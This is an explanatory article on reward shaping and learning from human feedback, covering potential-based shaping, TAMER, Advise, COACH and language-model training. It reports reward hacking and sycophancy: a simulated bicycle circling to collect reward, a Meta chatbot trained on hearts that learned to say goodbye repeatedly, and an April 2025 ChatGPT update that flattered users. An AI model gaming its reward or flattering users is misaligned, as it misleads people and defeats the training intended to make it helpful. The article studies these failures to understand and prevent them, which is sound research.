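# Reward Shaping from Human Feedback: How the Type, Timing and Sign of the Signal Change What Is Learned

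## From human judgement to training reward

Reward shaping from human feedback is a family of methods for training a machine using people's judgements of its behaviour. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner) tries actions, receives numbers that rate the results, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers. Engineers usually write the rule that produces those numbers, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in busy city traffic. Someone who could not write the rule can often still tell whether the machine did well by watching it, but it is difficult to turn that judgement into something a learning algorithm can use.

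### A robot in a corridor

A small robot starts against the wall at one end of a corridor, three squares from a charging dock at the other end. The square it stands on is its *state*. It has two *actions*, step forward and step back, and stepping back from the starting square leaves it where it is. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, such as always stepping forward or tossing a coin. The *reward* is a number it receives after each action, here 10 for stepping onto the dock, which ends the run, and 0 for any other step.

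A robot that counted only the next reward would have no reason to prefer either action until it stood beside the dock. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on. The *discount factor*, written gamma, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by gamma, the one after that by gamma squared, and so on. With gamma at 0.9, walking straight to the dock has a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. Bumping into the wall once first delays the 10 by a step and reduces the return to 7.29. If gamma were 1, the delay would not change the return. A learner with gamma at 0 is myopic, counting only the next reward.

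The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy would do on average. If the robot still chooses by tossing a coin, its expected return from the start is about 4.29. Stepping forward once and then going back to tossing the coin raises this to 4.72, so the forward step has an advantage of 0.43. Once the robot has learned always to step forward, the same step has an advantage of zero, because the policy would have taken it anyway, and bumping into the wall has an advantage of −0.81. A step's advantage therefore changes as the robot learns, even though its reward stays the same. Much of the disagreement about how to interpret human praise comes from this difference between reward and advantage.

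### Adding guidance without changing the goal

The corridor's reward is sparse, so a robot that chooses its moves by coin toss learns nothing until it happens to reach the dock, which could take very long in a large building. In classical reward shaping, the learner trains on the task's reward R plus a second reward F, but is judged on R alone. In a wider sense, the term also covers signals that replace R. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) developed the standard theory in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, where they asked which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

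The obvious addition, a bonus for every step towards the dock, fails because the robot can collect it repeatedly. With gamma set to 1 and a bonus of 1 per step, a robot that walks straight to the dock receives 13, made up of 3 in bonuses and 10 for docking. A robot that steps forward, steps back and then walks to the dock gets 14, and every further round trip adds another 1. The best policy under the combined reward is therefore to shuttle for ever and never dock. Klassen (2016) quotes a real case in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides named after the 1999 paper. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle with a reward for driving towards a goal and no punishment for driving away, and it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

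Discounting can hide the fault. With gamma at 0.9 and a bonus of 1, the straight walk in the corridor is worth 10.8 and endless shuttling only about 5.3, so the bonus does no harm. With a bonus of 5, shuttling is worth more than the straight walk, at 26.3 against 21.7. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the same hazard in reward code written by language models, where repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate this way, though it may still change which route the learner prefers.

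Ng and colleagues' remedy is to pay for changes in a quantity attached to each state. Call that quantity the potential, Φ (phi). For a move from state s to state s', the added reward is

F(s, s') = gamma × Φ(s') − Φ(s)

If gamma is 1 and the potential Φ is minus the distance to the dock, a step forward from the starting square raises the potential from −3 to −2 and earns +1. The step back lowers it to −3 and earns −1. The two rewards sum to zero, so moving back and forth no longer earns any net reward.

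The general argument is a matter of cancelling terms. Write out the added rewards along any path. The potential of each square on the way appears twice, with a plus sign when the robot arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and the discounting makes the two entries equal in size. After T steps only the ends survive:

gamma^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The dock has a potential of zero and the starting square has a potential of -3, so the added rewards on every path to the dock have a discounted sum of 3. With gamma at 0.9, a straight walk earns added rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which sum to 3 after discounting. A robot that first bumps into the wall earns 0.3 and then the same three amounts one step later, which also gives a discounted sum of 3. A robot that never docks ends up with 3 too, because gamma^T shrinks towards zero. Since every policy gets the same total bonus from a given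 start, the ranking of policies does not change.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes that shaping does not change the advantages either. An advantage is the difference between the value of an action and the value of the state, and shaping shifts both by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any transformation other than potential-based shaping, positive rescaling or shifting the reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

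The theorem has conditions that are easy to break in practice, including one about how a run ends. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the usual safeguard is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends the run. If the corridor also had an open stairwell with a higher potential than the dock, the last term would differ between the two endings, and the robot would receive extra reward for falling down the stairs.

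Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it does not necessarily speed up learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, for example by steering exploration away from useful parts of the environment. A good potential approximates the return that the best policy would get from each state. In the 1999 grid-world experiments, which Klassen summarises, each step gave a reward of −1, and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise sent the learner in a random direction. The experimenters set the potential to minus the grid distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the remaining return, and also tried half that value. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time.

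Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as starting the learner's value estimates at the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience corrects. Bahrpeyma restricts the exact equivalence to learners that keep a table of values. He cites work by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved the results of a learner that used a deep neural network, although the constant makes no difference in the idealised theory.

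Some human advice can be put into this safe form. Okudo and Yamada asked people to name intermediate states on the way to a goal and built a potential from the answers. Arbitrary advice has been harder to convert, as Bahrpeyma recounts. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential from whatever advice a person gave, and claimed that the best policy would stay the same. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that it might not, and that the correction needed to restore the guarantee removed much of the method's benefit in their tests. Their own alternative leaves the reward unchanged and uses the advice to influence which action the learner picks, with that influence fading to zero.

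### Where a human signal can enter

In that alternative, the human signal enters training at one of three points. If someone watches the corridor and says "good" at certain moments, the designer can convert each "good" into a number and add it to the task's reward, so that the robot pursues both approval and the dock. The designer can instead replace the reward of 10 for docking with a prediction of the person's approval. Or the "good" can act on the policy directly, making the step it refers to more likely without being included in any sum of rewards.

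Shaping in the classical sense adds a term to the task's reward, but the best-known methods for learning from people do something else. Bahrpeyma sorts them by what they do to that reward. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, replaces it with a model of the person's approval and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. COACH, by MacGlashan and colleagues, uses feedback to update the policy. Advise, by Griffith and colleagues, treats feedback as a label on which action is right. Among the additive methods he counted that revise their signal during training, Bahrpeyma found none driven by live human interaction, though he chose the methods as representative examples and not by a systematic search. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an exception outside that count, a method by Xiao and colleagues that learns an added reward from people's good-or-bad labels on single actions.

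The classical guarantee therefore does not cover most of the field. For a method that replaces the reward, it is unclear what the guarantee would mean, since there may be no separate task reward whose best policy could stay the same. Such methods may still work, and some have their own convergence results, but each needs its own argument. Adding approval as a plain bonus risks the same problem as in the bicycle example, since an agent can learn to repeat a loop that earns praise.

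### How a language model learns from feedback

Language models have the same components on a larger scale. The state is the user's request plus the text written so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training on feedback starts with a model that can already write and has usually been trained on answers written by people.

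Having a person score every answer during training would be slow and costly. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people find it hard to give consistent numbers, and that learning would stall while the program waited for them. Developers therefore collect a limited set of judgements, most often choices between two answers to the same request, and use them to fit a *reward model*, a second network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. The fitting uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice in which a larger gap between two scores means a more predictable choice. For problems with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, an automatic checker can supply the score instead, in which case the reward is not human feedback.

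The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a *policy-gradient update* adjusts the language model. In a simple version, the model writes four answers to one request, which might score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1, so the first answer has an estimated advantage of +1 and the last of −1. The update makes each token of the first answer somewhat more likely in its context and each token of the last somewhat less likely. The middle two have an advantage of 0, so their tokens are not pushed in either direction. Because the score covers the whole answer, a good sentence in a bad answer is also made less likely. This is the problem of *credit assignment*, working out which earlier actions a reward refers to. One fix, from Chan and colleagues, spreads the final score over the tokens in a way that, according to Bahrpeyma, is provably equivalent to classical potential-based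 shaping.

Repeated many times, the update can push the model towards text that the reward model scores highly and people do not like. The reward model learned from a certain range of answers, and its scores become unreliable outside that range. The usual brake is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the quantity that training maximises becomes

score − beta × log(probability of the answer now ÷ probability under the starting model)

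where beta sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start and beta is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.23. Unlike a potential-based term, this one is supposed to change which policy is best. It gives up some predicted approval for staying in territory where the prediction is worth something.

Some developers do not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on the recorded choices, so it belongs with the methods that act on the policy.

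### Type, timing and sign

Designers of such systems have to decide what kind of feedback people will give. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 141 papers and distinguished five established types, the first of which they call "quantitative". Their two running examples, a household robot and a text-writing model, show how the types differ.

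| Type | What the person gives | To a household robot | To a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | A judgement of how good the behaviour was | A mark from 1 to 5 for the cleaning | A thumbs up or down |
| Comparative | A choice between two or more examples | "The cushions look better than last time" | The better of two answers |
| Corrective | A better version of what the learner did | A route around the carpet for the wet mop | A rewritten passage |
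| Demonstration | An example, without reference to what the learner did | A person folding a shirt | A human-written answer |
| Descriptive | A statement about which features are good or bad | "Wooden surfaces need the special cleaner" | A written rule for all answers |

The second choice is timing. A person can judge each step, a stretch of behaviour or only the end result, and can do so at once or after the consequences are known. Feedback can also come early in training, when the learner makes many mistakes, or late, when its mistakes are rarer and harder to spot. The third choice is sign, which covers whether the person gives praise, punishment or both, and how the learner should interpret a lack of feedback.

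How much these choices matter depends on how a system interprets the human signal, and researchers have built systems on three interpretations. In the corridor example, the person says "good" when the robot steps forward. The first interpretation treats the word as a reward, so the robot should learn to predict such rewards and act to get them. The second treats it as a comment on current behaviour, much like an advantage, meaning that this step was better than what the robot usually does. The third treats it as evidence about what the person wants, perhaps for the robot to reach the dock, so the robot should work out the goal and pursue it even along routes nobody has praised.

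Under all three views, the robot should respond to a single "good" in much the same way. The views differ once the robot has mastered the corridor and the person, seeing nothing left to improve, stops saying it. A robot built on the first view may register a loss of reward even though its behaviour is still correct. Under the second view, silence is expected because a step the robot always takes has an advantage of zero. Under the third, the meaning of the silence depends on what the robot assumes about when people give feedback.

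## First view: the signal is a reward to predict and maximise

### The case for approval

If a person's "good" is a reward, a designer can keep the usual methods of reinforcement learning and change only where the reward comes from. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued for this by comparing approval with other ways of teaching a machine. Programming takes time and training. To demonstrate a task, a teacher has to be able to do it or steer the machine through it, which is hard with a many-motored robot or a simulated helicopter that only an expert can fly. To give advice, a teacher has to know what went wrong, and people can often see that a machine did badly without knowing why. To give approval, a teacher only has to watch, judge the behaviour and press a button.

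Trainers can use the same button for every task. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, add that trainers see the effect of their teaching as they teach, and speculate that giving approval takes less expertise and concentration than demonstrating the task. Trainers also don't have to write down the goal. A household robot could learn how one family likes its cushions without a definition of "tidy", and the family could later change the goal by praising a different arrangement.

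A person's signal can also carry more information than a coded reward. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, describe coded reward as flawless, since it defines success, but poor in information. It often gives good and bad moves the same number until the task is over. People can judge a move at once because they have some idea where it leads, but their signals are flawed because they make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

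### TAMER step by step

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone suppose that the trainer has an internal function H, which assigns a number to every action in every state. The program estimates H from the trainer's signals and acts on the estimate.

Suppose the robot is at the start of the corridor, and the program keeps a prediction of the person's approval for each action in each square, all starting at 0. The robot steps back into the wall, and the person presses "bad", which counts as −1. The prediction was 0, so the error is −1, and the program moves the prediction part of the way towards the signal, say a fifth, to −0.2. The prediction for stepping forward is still 0, which is higher, so the robot steps forward next time. The person presses "good", and the prediction for stepping forward rises to 0.2. After another "good" in the same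 square, it rises to 0.36. The robot behaves correctly as soon as the predictions are in the right order, even if they never reach the person's true values.

Real tasks have too many states to list in a table. TAMER therefore fits a regression model to features of the state and action, so that praise in one situation also raises the prediction in similar ones. When actions come too fast for a person to judge one by one, TAMER divides each signal among the most recent actions. When no signal arrives, it skips the update, since the trainer may have looked away or stopped because the robot is doing well.

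In these experiments, the program always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Knox and Stone found that this explored enough without random actions, because disapproval lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action has a higher one. However, if the trainer does not know about a good action, neither the trainer nor the program will search for it.

### Why gamma is zero, and the price

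A learner that chooses the action with the highest predicted approval, and ignores any approval that might follow, is doing reinforcement learning with the discount factor, gamma, set to 0. The value of an action is then its predicted reward. The learner does not have to estimate what will happen later, so the problem reduces to supervised learning, which is fitting a model to labelled examples. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's later effects when giving feedback.

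Mountain car, a standard test problem, shows how this can work. A car sits in a valley between two hills, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gather momentum. Until the car reaches the top, the coded reward is −1 per time step, whatever it does. A person who understands the trick can praise the car for reversing away from the top at the right moment, long before the benefit appears.

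The drawback is that the learner acquires a policy but no goal. In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone write that the trainer "is forced to micromanage the agent's behavior". If someone blocks the corridor and opens a side passage, the TAMER robot will keep pushing forward until a person has coached it through the detour. A far-sighted learner with a map and a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the dock could work out the new route alone, and might find a better route than any the trainer had in mind.

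Raising gamma is not a simple fix, because a far-sighted learner may circle to collect praise and never finish the task. Most earlier projects discounted human reward more steeply than is usual for coded reward, where gamma is rarely below 0.9. Several used 0.7 or 0.75. One used 0.99, but its time steps were five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value.

### From Tetris to bowling

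In the 2009 experiments, trainers pressed one key for praise and another for punishment. Nobody told them how the program learned, and in each task at least a quarter of them could not program. Nine people trained the program to play Tetris, where each action was the final placement of a piece and the trainers had time to judge it. In their instructions to this group, Knox and Stone mentioned about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training.

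By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Among the published learners that Knox and Stone list for comparison, one cleared 5 lines at that stage and the others roughly none. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate publications. One version of an earlier learner cleared about 42 lines by its third game, but its developers rejected that version because it soon got worse. Other methods cleared far more lines with more training, including a genetic algorithm that reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent.

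The mountain car results were closer. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 runs up the hill, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learned from the coded reward. One version was tuned for its first 3 runs and the other for 20. On average, the human-trained agents beat the 3-run version throughout and the 20-run version for about five runs, after which the 20-run version matched them. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the 20-run version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. Both experiments support approval as a way to learn quickly, but they give no reason to expect the best final performance, so Knox and colleagues later combined human reward with the task's own reward.

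These early agents used linear models on features the experimenters had chosen. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network so that the learner could work from the screen of the Atari game Bowling. Two successive game images contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for the network to learn to interpret from the roughly 1,000 signals a trainer gave in a session. The experimenters therefore first trained part of the network, without human feedback, to compress images from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct the images from those numbers. Only the small remaining part had to learn from human feedback. The program also stored every signal with the actions it might refer to and trained on the stored examples repeatedly.

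Nine trainers each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes and an expert player's by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that bowled better than they did. Another nine people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents made no progress. Two standard deep learning algorithms, trained on the game's score, also failed in 15 minutes, and Warnell and colleagues report that such methods fail even after 50 to 100 million steps.

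This kind of learner is therefore limited by the trainer's judgement, which can be much better than the trainer's play. But Bowling, the only game Warnell and colleagues tested, suits the method unusually well because it has four actions and the number of fallen pins soon shows whether a throw was good. The trainers tended to wait for that result before responding, so they were not predicting consequences in the way the argument for gamma at 0 suggests.

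### Hearts as a reward for a chatbot

A company with millions of users does not need to recruit trainers, because some users already react to answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, applied the reward view to these reactions at Meta, whose chatbot lets users attach a heart to an answer. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the last point, they compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as how many requests they had made. Users whose heart ratio was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These correlations do not show that training a chatbot to collect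 hearts would make more users stay.

Only about 0.1% of answers receive a heart. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict whether an answer would get one. They labelled answers with a heart 1 and all others 0. TAMER skips cases without feedback, but here they make up most of the data, and they include both answers that users disliked and answers they liked but did not mark. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats this ambiguity as the central problem of learning from such data, and separates whether a user likes an answer from whether the user reacts.

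The predictor still forecast users' responses well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

Han and colleagues then used the prediction as a reward to train a 70-billion-parameter model, alongside two reward models trained on annotators' choices, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward had its own set of requests. The model wrote four answers to each request and trained on the one the relevant reward model scored highest, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the live test, each version answered at least a million requests from randomly assigned users.

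| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate (live test) | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score (from the reward model) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations (offline test) | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is about 280 extra hearts per million answers, well outside the range of chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 19%. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every request as independent, although one user can make many.

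The table also shows that the aggressive version lost 16% of its helpfulness score. It had learned to say goodbye because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average answer to have one. It sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to someone who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their tone became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so a higher score did not indicate greater accuracy.

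This happened partly because the training scored each answer alone, which amounts to setting gamma to zero, so the model lost no reward by ending a conversation early. Han and colleagues limited the effect by giving hearts a low weight, and they suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released a ChatGPT update whose training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

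In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained models to predict whether users would give a thumbs up and whether they would continue chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They concluded that neither prediction was safe to maximise directly. Users tended to give a thumbs up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, and they often gave one at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. Meta now uses these predictions only to help rank sampled answers for training data. Its main reward comes from a model that predicts which answers trained annotators would choose, but this can fail too. In one version, the reward model scored the new chatbot's answers higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, yet in a live test a measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%. The team now aims to keep this win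 rate below 65%.

### A fixed quantity worth accumulating

Warnell and colleagues state the assumption behind all these systems, which is that a person's feedback follows a hidden function of only the state and the action. How well the learner was doing before has no effect. Knox and Stone had already doubted this in 2009. They expected trainers to raise their standards as the learner improved and called the function "a moving target", though they had not tested the idea. Their remedy was a model that keeps updating as new signals arrive, which treats the change as drift in something the program is trying to measure. If trainers judge each action against what the learner usually does, the change is part of what they mean, and averaging old and new signals combines judgments made against different standards.

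The reward view also assumes that more of the signal is better. TAMER doesn't sum reward over time, but it still chooses the action it predicts will earn the most approval, and a chatbot trained on heart reactions likewise favours whatever earns the most hearts. But a user who puts a heart on a goodbye is probably pleased with the conversation before it, and is not asking for the chatbot to say goodbye more often.

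## Second view: the signal comments on the learner's current behaviour

A piano teacher may praise a beginner for getting through a scale without stopping and say nothing when an advanced pupil does the same. On the second view, people judge machines the same way. "Good" means that an action was better than what the learner usually does, so the same action can earn praise early in training and none later.

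Praise that tapers off is weak evidence for this view, because tired trainers also give less feedback. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) therefore tested whether trainers would praise or punish the same step depending on the learner's history. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the trainer could move a slider between −50 and 50. Negative values meant scolding or a mild electric shock, positive values meant praise or treats, and 0 meant doing nothing.

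Each trainer watched three runs. The experimenters had programmed the dog in advance, and in the third run it always took the "alright" route. Only the first two runs differed between groups.

| Dog's first two runs | Mean feedback on the first step of the third run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers tended to praise a step after bad runs and punish the same step in the same place otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many people took part, but the first group differed clearly from each of the others. This feedback only partly matches the advantage. For a dog that always takes the long route, the first step of that route has an advantage of zero, so a trainer who judged only by improvement would not have moved the slider. Trainers punished this dog, and no less harshly than the one that had got worse.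 They seem to have compared the step with the best route as well as with the dog's usual behaviour.

### Rewards as messages

People who expect a learner to collect rewards should avoid rewarding it for going round in circles, but such loops do no harm if they expect it to read each reward as "that was right". Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) based an experiment on this difference in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. A dog had to follow a path along two sides of a three-by-three grid to reach a house, without entering the garden that filled the other four squares. Thirty-nine people each judged 24 single moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from −1 to +1.

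The experimenters then added up the rewards and punishments a dog would collect by walking most of the path, cutting back through the garden and starting again. The total for this loop averaged +1.20, and 36 of the 39 people had given feedback that made it positive. They did not think dogs would be indifferent to such a total. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), which gives a fuller account of the experiment, reports that 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. The results were much the same in a repeat with 80 people, half of whom could give only physical rewards and punishments and half only verbal ones.

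About two-fifths of the original group rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Another two-fifths rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one away from the house, perhaps to teach "stay on the path" first.

In a later experiment, 41 people trained a dog that improved and then performed perfectly for seven game days. Their praise for correct steps shrank but stayed well above zero. The praise was therefore between a fixed label, which would not shrink, and an advantage, which would disappear. While the dog was improving, people's ratings of its ability correlated at 0.93 with its true ability, so they could tell how good it was at the time.

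Ho and colleagues also had people train programs that actually learned, in three experiments with 180 participants each. Four of the six programs maximised reward, and two treated feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught all six to keep to the path, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence learned to finish the task reliably. The reward maximisers went in circles to collect praise, and their teachers did not reduce their praise in response. The maximisers could learn the task, since a simulated teacher who gave a large reward only for reaching the house, and punished wrong moves, could train all six programs. The pattern held when the learner was a virtual four-year-old instead of a dog. Ho and colleagues did not test learners described to participants as robots or AI.

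Human learners also interpret feedback according to what they think the teacher knows. Ho and colleagues describe work by Meyer and others in which people who believed the teacher knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. The experiments in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* found that people expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

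### Advise: each comment is a vote

The simplest way to build a learner on this view is to count each comment as a vote on whether the action was right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, did this in a method called Advise. It needs one number about the person, the reliability C, which is the probability that a vote is correct. If d is the number of "good" votes for an action minus the number of "bad" ones, the probability that the action is right is

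C^d ÷ (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

If C is 0.8 and stepping forward in the corridor has received three "good" votes and one "bad", d is 2. The probability of those four votes is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 if the step is right and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 if it is wrong. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the step is right is 0.1024 ÷ 0.1088, or 0.94. The "bad" vote cancels one of the "good" ones, so the formula, which uses only the difference, gives the same answer, 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. One more "good" vote raises the result to 0.98. An action without votes stays at 0.5, and so does every action if C is 0.5, because each vote is then as likely to be wrong as right.

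The learner also learns from the task's own reward. It estimates from its experience how likely each action is to be the best one, and Advise multiplies these probabilities by those from the votes. Griffith and colleagues assume that the person has a single right action in mind for each state, so votes for one action count against the others. Suppose unlucky early runs have left the robot with a probability of 0.3 for stepping forward and 0.7 for stepping back. The votes give 0.94 and 0.06, so the products are 0.28 for forward and 0.04 for back. Dividing each by their sum makes them add up to 1, and the robot steps forward with probability 0.87.

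Multiplying the two sources' probabilities is correct if their errors are independent. It also needs no separate setting for how much weight to give the person, because a source with no information gives every action the same probability and leaves the other source's relative probabilities unchanged.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. When the teacher commented on every move and was always right, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, on a scale where 0 is the score of a learner without feedback. A learner that added the same feedback to the game's reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher commented on half the moves and was right 80% of the time, Advise still scored highest in Frogger. In Pac-Man it scored 0.13, while the best method, which converted feedback into a bonus that affected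 only the choice of action, scored 0.25.

Griffith and colleagues then used the same settings in a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states. Feedback still improved learning with Advise but made almost no difference with the rival methods, whose settings depend on the size of the game. Advise has only one setting, the estimate of C, but a wrong estimate can hinder learning. With a true reliability of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.55, Advise learned hardly faster than it would have without a teacher. An estimate of 1.0 happened to help in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare.

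### Votes from real people

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers. Each watched recorded Pac-Man games on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A learner then played 1,000 games with this feedback available from the start and C set to 0.7. The researchers expected people to do worse than a simulated teacher that judged the same moves.

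Human teachers raised the learner's scores more than the simulated teacher did. Without feedback, the learner averaged 426 points on one board and 354 on the other. The simulated teacher raised these averages to 444 and 372, and the human teachers raised them to 462 and 413. The simulated teacher used one winning strategy and gave negative feedback on moves that belonged to others, whereas people could approve of several strategies. This version of the method could use such approval because it applied the formula to each action separately, so praise for one move did not count against another.

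Praising only one of several equally good routes can speed up learning. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, asked ten graduate students to judge a learner in a grid with pits, where a safe route and a risky one were equally short. Six preferred to teach the safe route. In simulations on this grid, the learner was slower when the teacher praised every best route than when the teacher praised only one, even the risky one. But in a larger grid with many equally good routes, learning was slowest when the teacher praised only one.

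The volunteers in the Pac-Man study judged games that the experimenters had played, so no learner was improving as they watched. The study shows that people's votes work as labels, but it could not show whether the votes would have changed with a learner's skill. If they do change, Advise has a problem because early votes stay in the count. Five "good" votes for a beginner's clumsy detour, for example, take five "bad" votes to cancel once the learner can do better.

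### COACH: the comment is an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback that changes as the learner improves. Animal trainers deliberately give such feedback, praising an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punishing it later. An action's advantage changes in the same way, as MacGlashan and colleagues show with a choice between three actions. If the actions lead to returns of 2, 5 and 8, the middle action's advantage is about +3 when the learner nearly always picks the worst action, and falls to about −3 once the learner nearly always picks the best.

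COACH uses each signal to adjust the policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

Here θ (theta) stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, α (alpha) for the size of the adjustment and f for the person's signal. The term π(s, a) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, punishment moves them the opposite way, and a signal of 0 leaves them unchanged.

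In the corridor, the policy needs only one parameter, the logarithm of the odds of stepping forward. It starts at 0, so the probability of stepping forward is 0.5, and ∇π ÷ π for a forward step is also 0.5. If α is 1 and the person's "good" after that step counts as +1, the parameter rises to 0.5 and the probability of stepping forward rises to 0.62.

The argument for convergence starts from a standard result, the policy gradient theorem. It says that the change in θ that raises the expected return fastest is a sum over all states and actions of

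d(s) × ∇π(s, a) × Q(s, a)

where d(s) measures how often the learner visits the state, with later visits discounted, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking the action. The learner never has to compute this sum. By following its own policy, it samples the states and actions, and dividing by π(s, a) corrects for choosing some actions more often than others. If the signal f equals Q on average, the average update therefore points in the direction of the sum.

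An advantage is Q minus the average return from that state, V(s). Subtracting V(s) doesn't change the average update, because the action probabilities in a state add up to 1 and raising some lowers others by the same total. Advantage feedback therefore improves the policy, on average, until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change would help, though this may not be the best policy overall. Standard actor-critic methods train a second component, the critic, to estimate the advantage. In COACH, the person provides this estimate, so the guarantee depends on the person judging both the consequences of an action and the learner's current habits.

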